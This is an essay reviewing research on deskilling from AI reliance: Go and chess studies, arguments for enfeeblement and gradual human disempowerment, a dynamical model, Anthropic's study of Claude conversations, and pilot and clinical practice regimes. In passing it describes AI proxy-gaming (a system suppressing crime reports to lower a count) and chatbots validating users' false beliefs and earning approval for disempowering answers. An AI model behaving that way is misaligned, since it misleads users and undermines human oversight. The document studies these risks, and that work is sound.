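Later studies make AI's effect on novelty less clear. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, who looked at sequences of up to 60 moves, because Beheim concentrated on the first two. He also found that openings had recently become less varied, as players went from many small groups to a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*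 (2026), which discusses his results, points out that variety peaked in the early 1980s and was falling well before AlphaGo, so AI can't have started the decline.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "strategic tension", which is high when the fate of many parts of the board depends on the same move. In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level. Professionals now play more like the programs in this respect. Among amateurs, stronger players have less tension in their games, so greater skill alone doesn't explain the rise among professionals.

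Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early Go programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were still much weaker than professionals, so something else, perhaps online play, may have begun the change. People also seem to find the new style hard. In their data, human error rates in balanced positions climb through the later middle game as fights accumulate, while programs' rates stay low.

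In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against the AI program KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, said that even three stones would have been difficult if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI.

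Shin was more cautious and said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap. In *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse tells the game designer Frank Lantz that he thinks the organisers turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. He says another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who get the same head start, though those games allow only a minute a move.

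The second game shows how hard it is to separate memory from understanding. KataGo began a long, complicated sequence that AI had introduced to Go, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Morse says Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo. Later in the game, in a position nobody could have memorised, Shin had to decide whether to cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. He cut it and won.

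Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train by reproducing AI moves instead of developing their own style, and that the player Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's more than 37% of the time. That percentage is poor evidence of copying, because in data from Minkyu Shin and colleagues, about 40% of professional moves since 1950 matched KataGo's choice, and most of those players never saw a strong program. Those data cover only opening moves, however, so the two figures may not be comparable.

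Ordinary players may not gain as much as professionals, who study for many hours a day. Riedl and Bogert followed about 52,000 people on the chess site Lichess, where anyone can have Stockfish analyse a finished game for free. People who used the analysis improved, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for motivation. Stronger players used it more and benefited more from it, so access to AI widened the gap between them and weaker players. It also made people's play less varied.

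Their way of allowing for motivation is open to doubt because it relies partly on when each player first used the analysis, and keen players may well discover it sooner. They also looked only at each person's first 50 games against computer opponents, which may be too few to learn much. But they found that players asked for an analysis after 21% of their wins and only 11% of their losses, a habit that would limit anyone's progress.

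## Judging whether dependence adds up to a loss of human control

Losing to a chess program doesn't affect a player's job or her vote. Some writers on AI risk worry about what happens when machines are also better than people at the work that gives people a say in how society runs. Each person might then have a good reason to let an ability lapse, but people as a whole might still lose control.

### Where the worry comes from

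In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a machine supplies everything they need. When it starts to fail, nobody understands it well enough to mend it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell develops this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far spent a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. Written records were not enough, because a book on bridge-building is useful only once someone learns to build bridges from it. A machine that can build the bridge itself removes the practical reason to learn. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, because years of study may look pointless to each person, but if everyone gives up, humanity loses its independence. He thinks the remedy is cultural rather than technical, and he hopes for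 a society that values ability over comfort.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika call the danger enfeeblement in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They describe people handing so many important functions to machines that know-how erodes, until humanity depends on machines completely and can't govern itself. They also describe organisations handing control to AI to keep up with competitors, in which case people lose their influence first, then lose their skills because they are economically irrelevant and have little incentive to learn.

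Paul Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) describes how people could lose control without losing any skills. Machine learning works best on measurable goals, which are often only stand-ins for what people want. For example, a city that wants less crime can count reported crimes, but a powerful system told to lower that number might discourage people from reporting them. Christiano expects the gap between such measures and what people want to widen as systems become more capable, until human reasoning is too weak by comparison to correct the problem.

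AI researchers have written very little about deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, and none from 2022 to 2025 dealt with deskilling. But a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and much of the research is published elsewhere. The colonoscopy studies, for example, appeared in medical journals.

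### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed argument that people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. It has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state currently give people a fair amount of what they want.
2. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without human work.
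3. If machines do the work, that need disappears, and deliberate steering gets weaker too.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses of influence in one system cause losses in the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The second step is the least familiar, because no society has ever run without human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because she earns money from work that others need. If nobody needs her work, companies have less reason to provide what she wants.

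Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse to fire on a crowd. Armed machines that always obeyed would remove this limit on a dictator's power. Oil-rich states are the closest existing example of governments that need their citizens less, because they can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes.

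The evidence from oil is mixed, though. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth goes with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals didn't make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even the most oil-dependent government needs human officials and soldiers, so we can't learn from these countries what would happen if a state could run without people.

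In the argument about culture, ideas and customs spread from person to person. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed in it would tend to die out with its believers, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. If AI systems also wrote, chose and passed on ideas, a harmful idea could outlast the people it hurt. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it depends on AI systems exchanging ideas largely among themselves.

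Using a healthy system to correct a failing one may only move the problem. Suppose machines take most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy coffee, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so the problem has moved from the economy to the state. Influence in one system can also be used to do harm in others, as when tobacco companies spent their profits on changing both laws and public attitudes to smoking.

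Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in the direction of the economy or the government. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are livelier than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The argument for relative disempowerment is stronger, because it requires only that machines do most of the important work and make most of the decisions. Absolute disempowerment also requires laws, property and charity to fail.

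### Becoming less able, and being outcompeted

Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse, but people can lose influence while their abilities stay the same or improve. Suppose people and machines each produce the same amount today. Human output then grows 2% a year, and machine output doubles every year. After t years, the human share of all output is:

share = 1.02ᵗ ÷ (1.02ᵗ + 2ᵗ)

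After one year, this is 1.02 ÷ 3.02, or about 34%. After five years, it is 1.10 ÷ 33.10, or about 3%. People are producing 10% more than when they started, and nobody has forgotten anything. Changing the human growth rate makes surprisingly little difference:

| Human output each year | Human output after 5 years (now = 1) | Human share after 1 year | Human share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
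| Falls 2% | 0.90 | 33% | 2.7% |
| Stays the same | 1.00 | 33% | 3.0% |
| Grows 2% | 1.10 | 34% | 3.3% |
| Grows 20% | 2.49 | 38% | 7.2% |
| Doubles | 32 | 50% | 50% |

A population that studied hard enough to raise its output by 20% a year, which no country has ever sustained for long, would still produce only 7% of the total after five years. The yearly doubling of machine output is an assumption made to keep the arithmetic clear, and the human share would fall more slowly if machine output grew more slowly. The table also measures the quantity of output rather than spending. If machine-made goods became very cheap, people might spend most of their money on what other people make, and the human share of spending would fall more slowly than the human share of output.

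Both kinds of loss have happened. Britain's handloom weavers still knew how to weave after power looms arrived, but they could no longer make a living from it. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, kept their jobs while their skills declined.

Each loss also needs a different test, because a country's people could do well on tests of ability while losing influence every year. Researchers have to measure unassisted performance to detect enfeeblement. To detect whether machines are outcompeting people, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how hard laws have become for people to understand.

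Being outcompeted can lead to enfeeblement. Firms and students who expect a machine to take over a task have less reason to invest in the skills for it, even before the machine arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and point out that the expectation can be self-fulfilling, since a shortage of skilled people makes the machine more necessary. The fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI would fit this pattern, though how much of the fall AI caused is uncertain.

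### Whether people could keep control without being needed

A retired landlord does no work but can still pay a builder to mend his roof. Similarly, people who own the machines could receive all of the machines' income even if they did only 3% of the work. On this view, a fall in the human share of output is harmless as long as property rights hold.

Kulveit and colleagues cite two replies. Beren Millidge (2025) argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly, and gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018) consider the possibility that AI leaves people too weak to defend their property. The value of a land deed depends on courts and police enforcing it, and governments have seized property many times.

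The example of the aristocracy is better evidence that a group can lose relative power than that it will be ruined, because many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations. Governments could also build machines that enforce property law more reliably than people do. But this wouldn't help the many people who own almost nothing. Property rights could keep owners comfortable while everyone else depended on their goodwill.

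Voters might also protect people whose work isn't needed. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet democracies pay them large sums, partly because they vote. This counts against the idea that a government ignores anyone it can do without. The parallel is imperfect, because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and their taxes pay for most pensions. People would also have to see the danger before they lost the means to act on it, which is hard if relative disempowerment looks like prosperity.

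A more technical hope is that each person could have an AI delegate that represents her interests in markets or politics. People already hire accountants to handle tax disputes they can't follow, and a faithful AI could likewise act for them in every decision they are too slow to make. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list such delegates among the measures worth developing. Delegates would help most where people lose influence because events move too fast or laws are too complicated.

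Faithful AI delegates would help less where people have nothing to offer. A brilliant lawyer can get a good deal for a client whose work a company needs, but can't make the company need that work. Companies may also prefer delegates that cut corners to win, so owners who insist on their own values could lose business to owners who don't. And each person would need a way to know that her delegate was faithful, which is hard if she has to ask another AI.

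Perhaps the best objection to the argument is that if AI systems did what people asked, people could also ask them how to avoid losing control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society can drift away from human interests even when every AI follows its instructions, because companies and countries are still trying to beat their rivals. Countries may keep buying weapons even when they all know that an arms race is harmful. But AI could also make agreements easier to negotiate and cheaper to monitor, and nobody knows whether this would outweigh the pressure to compete. Kulveit and colleagues don't say how likely their outcome is, and their argument is more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast.

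### What people can gain by improving themselves

If the danger is enfeeblement, the direct remedy is for people to keep and improve their abilities. One benefit is better oversight, because people who check a system's work are more prone to automation bias if they have lost the relevant skill.

Political judgement matters even if machines do all the paid work. A voter deciding whether to let AI run the courts needs some idea of what a fair trial is, and if she gets that idea from an AI, her vote is a weak check on AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring AI systems and their outputs to be easy for people to understand. That requirement would be useless if people could no longer read a law or follow a budget.

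People who keep an ability can also change their minds about relying on automation. Suppose a country needs 64,000 operators to run its power grid without AI, and a skilled operator can train three beginners in two years, so the number of operators can quadruple every two years. If the country kept 1,000 operators, it would need six years to get back to 64,000. If it kept 16,000, it would need two years. If it kept none, the first new operators would have to learn from manuals.

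Even if people keep the skills to do without machines, a society may be unable to bear the loss of output from switching them off. In the example where machine output doubles, a society that switched off its machines after five years would give up 97% of what it produces. Switching them off would be even harder in the sixth year, however skilled its people were. Keeping human skills therefore preserves the option of reversing course more plausibly for a power grid or a court system than for a whole economy.

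Self-improvement helps much less when the danger is being outcompeted. Bargaining power depends on what the other side loses if you walk away. Suppose a ferry crew's strike loses the company $200,000 a day in fares. The crew can then ask for a lot. But if machines can run the ferries for $5,000 a day, a strike costs the company at most that much. If the crew became twice as good at sailing, replacing it would take perhaps $10,000 of machine time a day, still a twentieth of what a strike used to cost. The ceiling on wages in Restrepo's model works the same way.

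The same is true of soldiers and taxpayers. A better-trained soldier can't restrain a government that no longer needs soldiers. People who want to keep influence in such a world need other sources of it, such as votes, legal rights or part ownership of the machines. These would be easier to secure while companies and governments still need people's work. Education and judgement don't create this influence, but they help people use it well and notice when they are losing it.

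### Making people more capable

Some people hope to keep up with machines by changing human biology, for example by choosing embryos with genes associated with intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that picking the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by about 11 points, if scientists could predict the genetic part of intelligence very well. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the gain would be about 2.5 points with the genetic predictors then available.

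Either way, a child from an embryo chosen in 2027 will be 20 in about 2047. In the output example, the ratio of machine output to human output grows by a factor of 1.96 each year (2 ÷ 1.02). A treatment that doubled everyone's output overnight would delay the fall in the human share by about one year, and a tenfold increase would delay it by less than three and a half years. This is why many people think enhancement is too slow.

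Brain implants could in principle take effect sooner, because adults can have them. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people need a faster connection to computers to keep up with AI. But the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2025), estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, roughly the speed of a fast typist. If the brain is that slow, a faster connection to computers won't help much.

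An implant could avoid this by doing the thinking itself, but the person would still depend on a machine. Russell raises a more basic objection in *Human Compatible*, that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake.

The objection about speed assumes that machines keep improving. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and have suggested using the time to make some people much smarter so that they can work out how to build AI safely. Enhancement would then help with oversight, where a few exceptional people might matter, and nobody would need to match the machines' output. But this plan depends on the halt, which would itself remove most of the competitive pressure.

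### A mathematical model of people and AI

In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) ask whether reliance on AI could push human ability past a point from which it cannot recover. Their model has three variables. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Y is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill people have acquired. Both use a scale like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Z is the capability of machines.

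Without AI, the two human variables change each year as follows (with the numbers rounded):

dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

The negative terms mean that each ability fades unless something maintains it. The last terms mean that each ability supports the other, since knowledge helps people reason and reasoning helps them acquire knowledge. The two settle at about X = 88 and Y = 105, values meant to resemble those of a healthy 60-year-old.

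AI can change any of the four coefficients that multiply X or Y:

coefficient with AI = coefficient without AI + ω × H, where H = R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1)

R is machine capability divided by a combined human score. H rises with R, from close to 0 when machines are much weaker than people to nearly 1 when they are much stronger. Each coefficient has its own ω, which is the largest change AI can make to it and can be positive or negative. Jolakoski and colleagues used benchmark scores published in 2025 to estimate R at 0.54, which makes H 0.08, so AI's effect would be at 8% of its maximum.

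A third equation makes Z rise towards a ceiling so quickly that the analysis treats it as already there:

Z = K₀ + 0.22X + 0.31Y

K₀ is the part of machine capability that doesn't depend on people. The other terms mean that machines get worse if people do.

The model can produce improvement as well as decline. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster, by up to a fraction n of the normal rate, but also makes reasoning contribute more to knowledge, by up to a fraction p. Both abilities fall if p is less than n. Knowledge rises while reasoning falls if p is between n and 1.89n, and both rise if p is higher. With n = 0.5, the model gives these changes in points:

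| p | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

The figure of 1.89 comes entirely from the four coefficients in the model without AI. Jolakoski and colleagues chose those coefficients from a range that would give plausible ageing, and other choices that meet their conditions put the boundary anywhere from about 1.2 to more than 5. So the model supports the idea that a boundary exists, but gives almost no indication of where it is.

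The point of no return appears when AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. People then know less, so they reason less well, which raises R and strengthens AI's effect. If AI can subtract at most 1.5 times the original contribution, the stable level of human ability disappears once K₀ passes 11.98 (a saddle-node bifurcation). Within the range studied, this happens only if the maximum effect is at least 1.23 times the original contribution. When AI instead weakens the contribution of knowledge to reasoning, the threshold is about 2.6 times. Close to the point of no return, people recover more slowly from a temporary setback, which could in theory serve as a warning.

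These thresholds are hard to take literally. At the point of no return, reasoning has fallen to 51 and knowledge to 33, about four and a half standard deviations below average. The paper treats only scores from 40 to 140 as interpretable. Machine capability has also fallen by then, from 52 on the benchmark to 33, because the equation ties it to human ability. A collapse in which machines get much worse isn't the one most people fear. In another part of the model, abilities rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle, and reasoning ranges from 9 to 43.

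The largest gap, which Jolakoski and colleagues acknowledge, is that they varied the values of ω instead of estimating them from data. They know of no study that has followed people's abilities over years of AI use. The threshold of 1.23 also depends on how much knowledge people would maintain without using their reasoning. It ranges from 0.89 to 1.87 under other assumptions that fit the ageing data equally well. The model describes one average person and assumes that human and machine ability can be measured on the same scale.

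One useful point from the model is that a small effect on today's test scores doesn't rule out a large one later if the effects reinforce each other. The model doesn't include an economy or a government, so it covers only enfeeblement. Even in its most hopeful case, where people get smarter, machines could still outcompete them.

### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about a smaller kind of disempowerment, based on 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

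By one definition, someone is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill, then, isn't necessarily disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where he wants. Losing a skill matters if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on what they care about.

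Nobody can read a person's true values from a chat, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In severe cases, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the government was persecuting him, or a user might rely on it for all her moral judgements. These are the rates that Anthropic gives for severe cases:

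| What was at risk | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user's own value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that fit the user's values | 1 in 6,000 |

The potential for harm was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development. In about 1 conversation in 2,500, the user showed severe dependence, for example by saying she couldn't get through the day without the chatbot.

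Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

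Most of these users asked what to do or say and usually accepted the answer, without being tricked into giving up their judgement. The study can't show whether they had become less able to decide for themselves, because it looked at single conversations and never tested anyone without AI. It also didn't compare them with people who asked a friend, and a friend might have been just as quick to call a boyfriend toxic.

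The ratings are uncertain too. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test with only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only when a human chose "severe".

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether people relied on Claude more or whether different people left ratings, so the rise is weak evidence of a trend. The study also can't show that society as a whole is losing control.

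The ratings are more relevant to that question. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Approval fell below average when users had acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. Companies use people's preferences to train chatbots, and Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. This is a small example of the problem Christiano described, because a thumbs-up is easier to measure than good judgement.

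## Choosing which abilities to keep and how to practise them

Practising ten abilities for an hour a week each would take a quarter of a 40-hour working week, so even people who think skills matter have to give some up. The choice is easier if they first split a job into parts. A colonoscopy, for example, involves steering the camera and searching the picture, and detection software does only some of the searching.

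### Sorting an ability

Each part of a job can then go into one of four groups:

| What to do with the ability | When this makes sense |
|---|---|
| Let it go | Failures are cheap, or people can relearn the task before much harm is done |
| Keep it in reserve among a few people | Failures are costly and relearning is slow, but there is time to call someone in |
| Keep it in everyone who does the work | Harm comes before help can arrive, or people need the ability to check the machine |
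| Go on extending it | Better people still produce better results, or someone values the ability for itself |

When people can see that the machine has failed, the choice among the first three groups depends mostly on timing. Let D be the time between the failure and serious damage, C the time it takes to bring in someone who can still do the task, and R the time it takes to relearn it. C is usually shorter than R, which gives three cases:

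- If D is shorter than C, everyone who does the work needs the ability.
- If D is between C and R, a few people can keep it on behalf of the rest.
- If D is longer than R, people can let it go and relearn it when they need it.

The copilots of flight 447 had about four minutes, and nobody could board the aircraft to help, so they needed to be able to fly it manually themselves. The Finnish accountants could turn to the software maker's experts for help, although nobody had planned for this.

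Whether practice is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do. If practising would be a greater burden than the losses it prevents, people can let the ability go even when D is short.

When a mistake would go unnoticed, deciding whether to keep an ability requires a separate test, because people won't know to call for help. If a simple check would reveal the mistake, nobody needs the full ability. Otherwise, whoever approves the machine's work needs it, and must be good enough to correct more wrong answers than they introduce.

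The last group can overlap with the others. A profession should keep developing an ability if more skilled people still improve the result, or if someone has to understand the machine's work to decide what to do next. Someone who values an ability for its own sake has a good reason to pursue it, but an employer needs a stronger reason to require it.

A reserve of people who keep an ability needs enough members that at least one is likely to be available when needed. If each member is available 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least one is 97% with three people and 99% with four. The members also need practice and successors. A reserve can also disappear without warning, because a hospital that relies on experts at another hospital loses its reserve if the other hospital stops maintaining the ability too.

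When it is unclear whether an ability is worth keeping, it is usually safer to keep a small reserve of people who practise it. An organisation can disband an unneeded reserve in a day, but may need years to rebuild one.

Tsim and colleagues propose sorting tasks differently, for each medical trainee. AI does tasks that the trainee knows nothing about, supports her reasoning on tasks she partly understands, and works alongside her on tasks she has mastered. She learns the remaining tasks from human experts, including those where letting AI take over would unacceptably damage her training. Tasks can move between groups as she learns, an advantage over sorting them once for a whole profession.

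But the scheme relies on trainees accurately judging what they know. Tsim and colleagues cite a study by Cleary and colleagues (2019) of 157 first-year medical students, in which 95–98% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. A supervisor who has test results from the trainees' unaided work should therefore do the sorting. Tsim and colleagues offer their scheme as a theory to test, and they have no trial showing that trainees who follow it learn more.

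### Arithmetic, polyps and code

Most adults can stop practising long division. A calculator failure rarely hurts anyone, someone nearby usually has another calculator, and a person who once learned the method could probably relearn it from a textbook in an afternoon.

Estimation is worth keeping because a calculator works with whatever numbers someone types, including wrong ones. Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and needs half a milligram of a drug per kilogram. The dose is 6 milligrams, but a nurse who misplaces the decimal point gets 60. She will catch the mistake only if she expected something near 6. Everyone who acts on numbers at work should therefore be able to estimate, and schools have to teach enough arithmetic to make that possible. People who enjoy multiplying large numbers in their heads can keep improving at it.

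Timing matters less for polyp detection. If the software crashes, the doctor can finish without it or book another appointment, although the patient would have to take laxatives again. Checking matters more, because nothing alerts the doctor to a missed growth, and it may go unnoticed for years. In a letter about the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that current software doesn't warn doctors when they have exposed the bowel wall poorly or inspected it too quickly. The software also seems to have done little to improve detection of serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas and can also turn into cancer.

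Everyone who does colonoscopies should therefore keep the ability to search unaided, and learning to find more serrated polyps is a good way to extend it. This could change if software improves. A hospital could count the growths that doctors find but the software doesn't mark. If that number fell almost to zero over thousands of procedures, a reserve of doctors with this ability might be enough. But doctors who have stopped searching would also find nothing extra, so the hospital should count only the results of doctors who have recently shown, on recorded colonoscopies, that they can still search.

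Whether people need to be able to read program code depends on the program. If an AI agent writes a script to rename someone's holiday photos, the owner can keep a backup and check the result, so nobody needs to read the script. In a bank's payment system, a fault might send money to the wrong accounts for weeks, and automated tests find only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. The people who approve changes to that system should therefore be able to read the code they are approving.

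The bank's programmers won't be able to read all the code their agents write. If a programmer can carefully read 300 lines an hour and agents write 6,000 lines a day, each day's code would take her 20 hours to read. The bank has to decide which parts people must understand, such as those that move money or check passwords, and keep those parts small. It can let programmers forget how to write routine code from memory, as long as they still practise finding faults. They should also keep getting better at deciding what the program should do, since agents have so far been weaker at judgement than at engineering.

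### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines have decades of experience in maintaining a skill that a machine normally replaces. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a notice to airlines from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported that errors in manual handling had increased. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload was low. It suggested doing so outside the band of high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly close above one another and normally rely on autopilot. Flight 447's autopilot disconnected in that band, so pilots have to practise for such a failure mainly in a simulator.

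The notice was only advice. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), from the European Union's regulator, EASA, also states that its recommendations are not mandatory. The FAA issued another notice in 2017, then drew up a survey of 324 operators to find out what they had done in response.

The FAA's fullest guidance is *Flightpath Management* (2022), which it lists as active. The FAA wants every pilot to be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and recommends that pilots at least occasionally fly the whole departure and arrival that way. It says the captain should decide when, taking account of the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. It also says pilots should practise with different parts of the automation switched off, since real failures don't always disable all of it.

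This guidance isn't binding either, but it lists manoeuvres that separate, binding training rules require pilots to practise by hand. They include recovering from a stall and flying when airspeed readings are unreliable, as they were at the start of the flight 447 accident. US airlines therefore have to train pilots for certain emergencies, but can largely choose how much hand-flying to allow on ordinary flights.

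Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots in simulators and found that those with more recent practice flew by hand more precisely. This supports regular practice, but it doesn't show how many hours are enough, because the researchers compared pilots in different jobs and didn't assign the practice at random.

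Practice can also leave pilots unprepared for surprises if the exercises are too predictable. The FAA warns that many required exercises are so familiar that they may not measure skill outside those exercises. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave airline pilots simulated emergencies, some presented as they are in training and others unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower and varied more. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two small groups of pilots, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group did better in a later surprise test.

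Airlines should therefore vary the faults in pilot training and not announce them. One FAA suggestion is to fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust, the usual steering cues or guidance from air traffic control. Such training takes more preparation than repeating the same engine failure every six months.

Despite this advice, dependence seems to be growing. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group of the UN's aviation agency found many pilots too reliant on automation and lacking basic hand-flying skills. The group blamed insufficient training and guidance.

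### Switching AI off in hospitals

Doctors have proposed practice similar to hand-flying. In letters about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation without AI, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want regular sessions without AI for trainees, along with formal tests of competence.

Neither letter includes evidence that these sessions work, and the existing studies are hard to interpret. Doctors at the Japanese clinic regularly worked without the software, and their unaided detection didn't decline. But the Polish doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection fell. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some doctors to a weekly session without AI and later testing everyone on the same recordings.

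The sessions may also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues noted in their reply to the letters that AI improved detection in randomised trials, whereas many observational studies found no benefit. The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that the harm depends on the doctor's experience. If the software caused all of the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had it, those who switch it off will miss polyps of at least 5 millimetres in about 8 more patients in every 100. Experienced doctors did no better with the software, so their patients would probably lose little.

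Unaided practice is therefore riskiest for the patients of beginners, who may need that practice most. A hospital could let a trainee search a section of bowel unaided, then have her search it again with the software on. The second search keeps the camera in the patient for longer, so recorded colonoscopies may be better for much of the practice.

Pedersen and colleagues mention a curriculum that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published for using AI safely and effectively. A curriculum can help schools and hospitals agree on what trainees should know, but Levartovsky and Kopylov caution that guidelines in this field are based on little evidence. Hospitals also need staff and time to carry out a society's recommendations.

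### Trying before looking

People can also practise without giving up the machine's help by doing the task themselves before they see its answer. A radiologist could mark a scan before looking at the AI's marks, and a programmer could write down where she thinks the fault is before asking an agent.

Bertsch and colleagues (2007) pooled 86 studies and found that people remembered material about 0.4 standard deviations better when they had produced it themselves than when they had read it. Most of these studies used simple material such as word lists. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help also improved more, though they chose when to ask.

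Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to make decisions about meals with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. But they tended to like the most effective designs least, which is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its product.

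These studies measured memory and error-catching over a short period, so they don't show that trying first preserves a professional's skill for years. Trying first seems likely to help, because the person keeps practising the skills that would otherwise fade.

Trying first also lets a hospital continuously measure unassisted performance without switching the AI off, as long as it records each radiologist's first answer. The scores may be too low, because people who know the AI's answer is coming may not try very hard. A busy radiologist might even mark anything just to make the AI's answer appear. The hospital could discourage this by occasionally giving her an old scan with a known result and withholding the AI's answer until she has signed the report.

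Trying a task before seeing the machine's answer doesn't suit every job. Colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is looking, so a doctor who tries first has to examine the same section twice. Trying first also saves less time than accepting the machine's answer, and people often buy the machine to save time.

### Assistants that discourage copying

Another option is to change the assistant. Among Turkish pupils, hints prevented the loss that a plain chatbot caused, but withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and anyone can open a different chatbot. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) instead left the answers available and told people how their use of the assistant was affecting their own practice.

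Researchers recruited 720 adults living in the UK for an online experiment in August 2026 and analysed the results of 704. Participants practised ten problems with fractions and then took a six-problem test without AI. In four of the five randomly assigned groups, people could use an AI assistant during practice. The assistant gave guidance by default and the complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for it.

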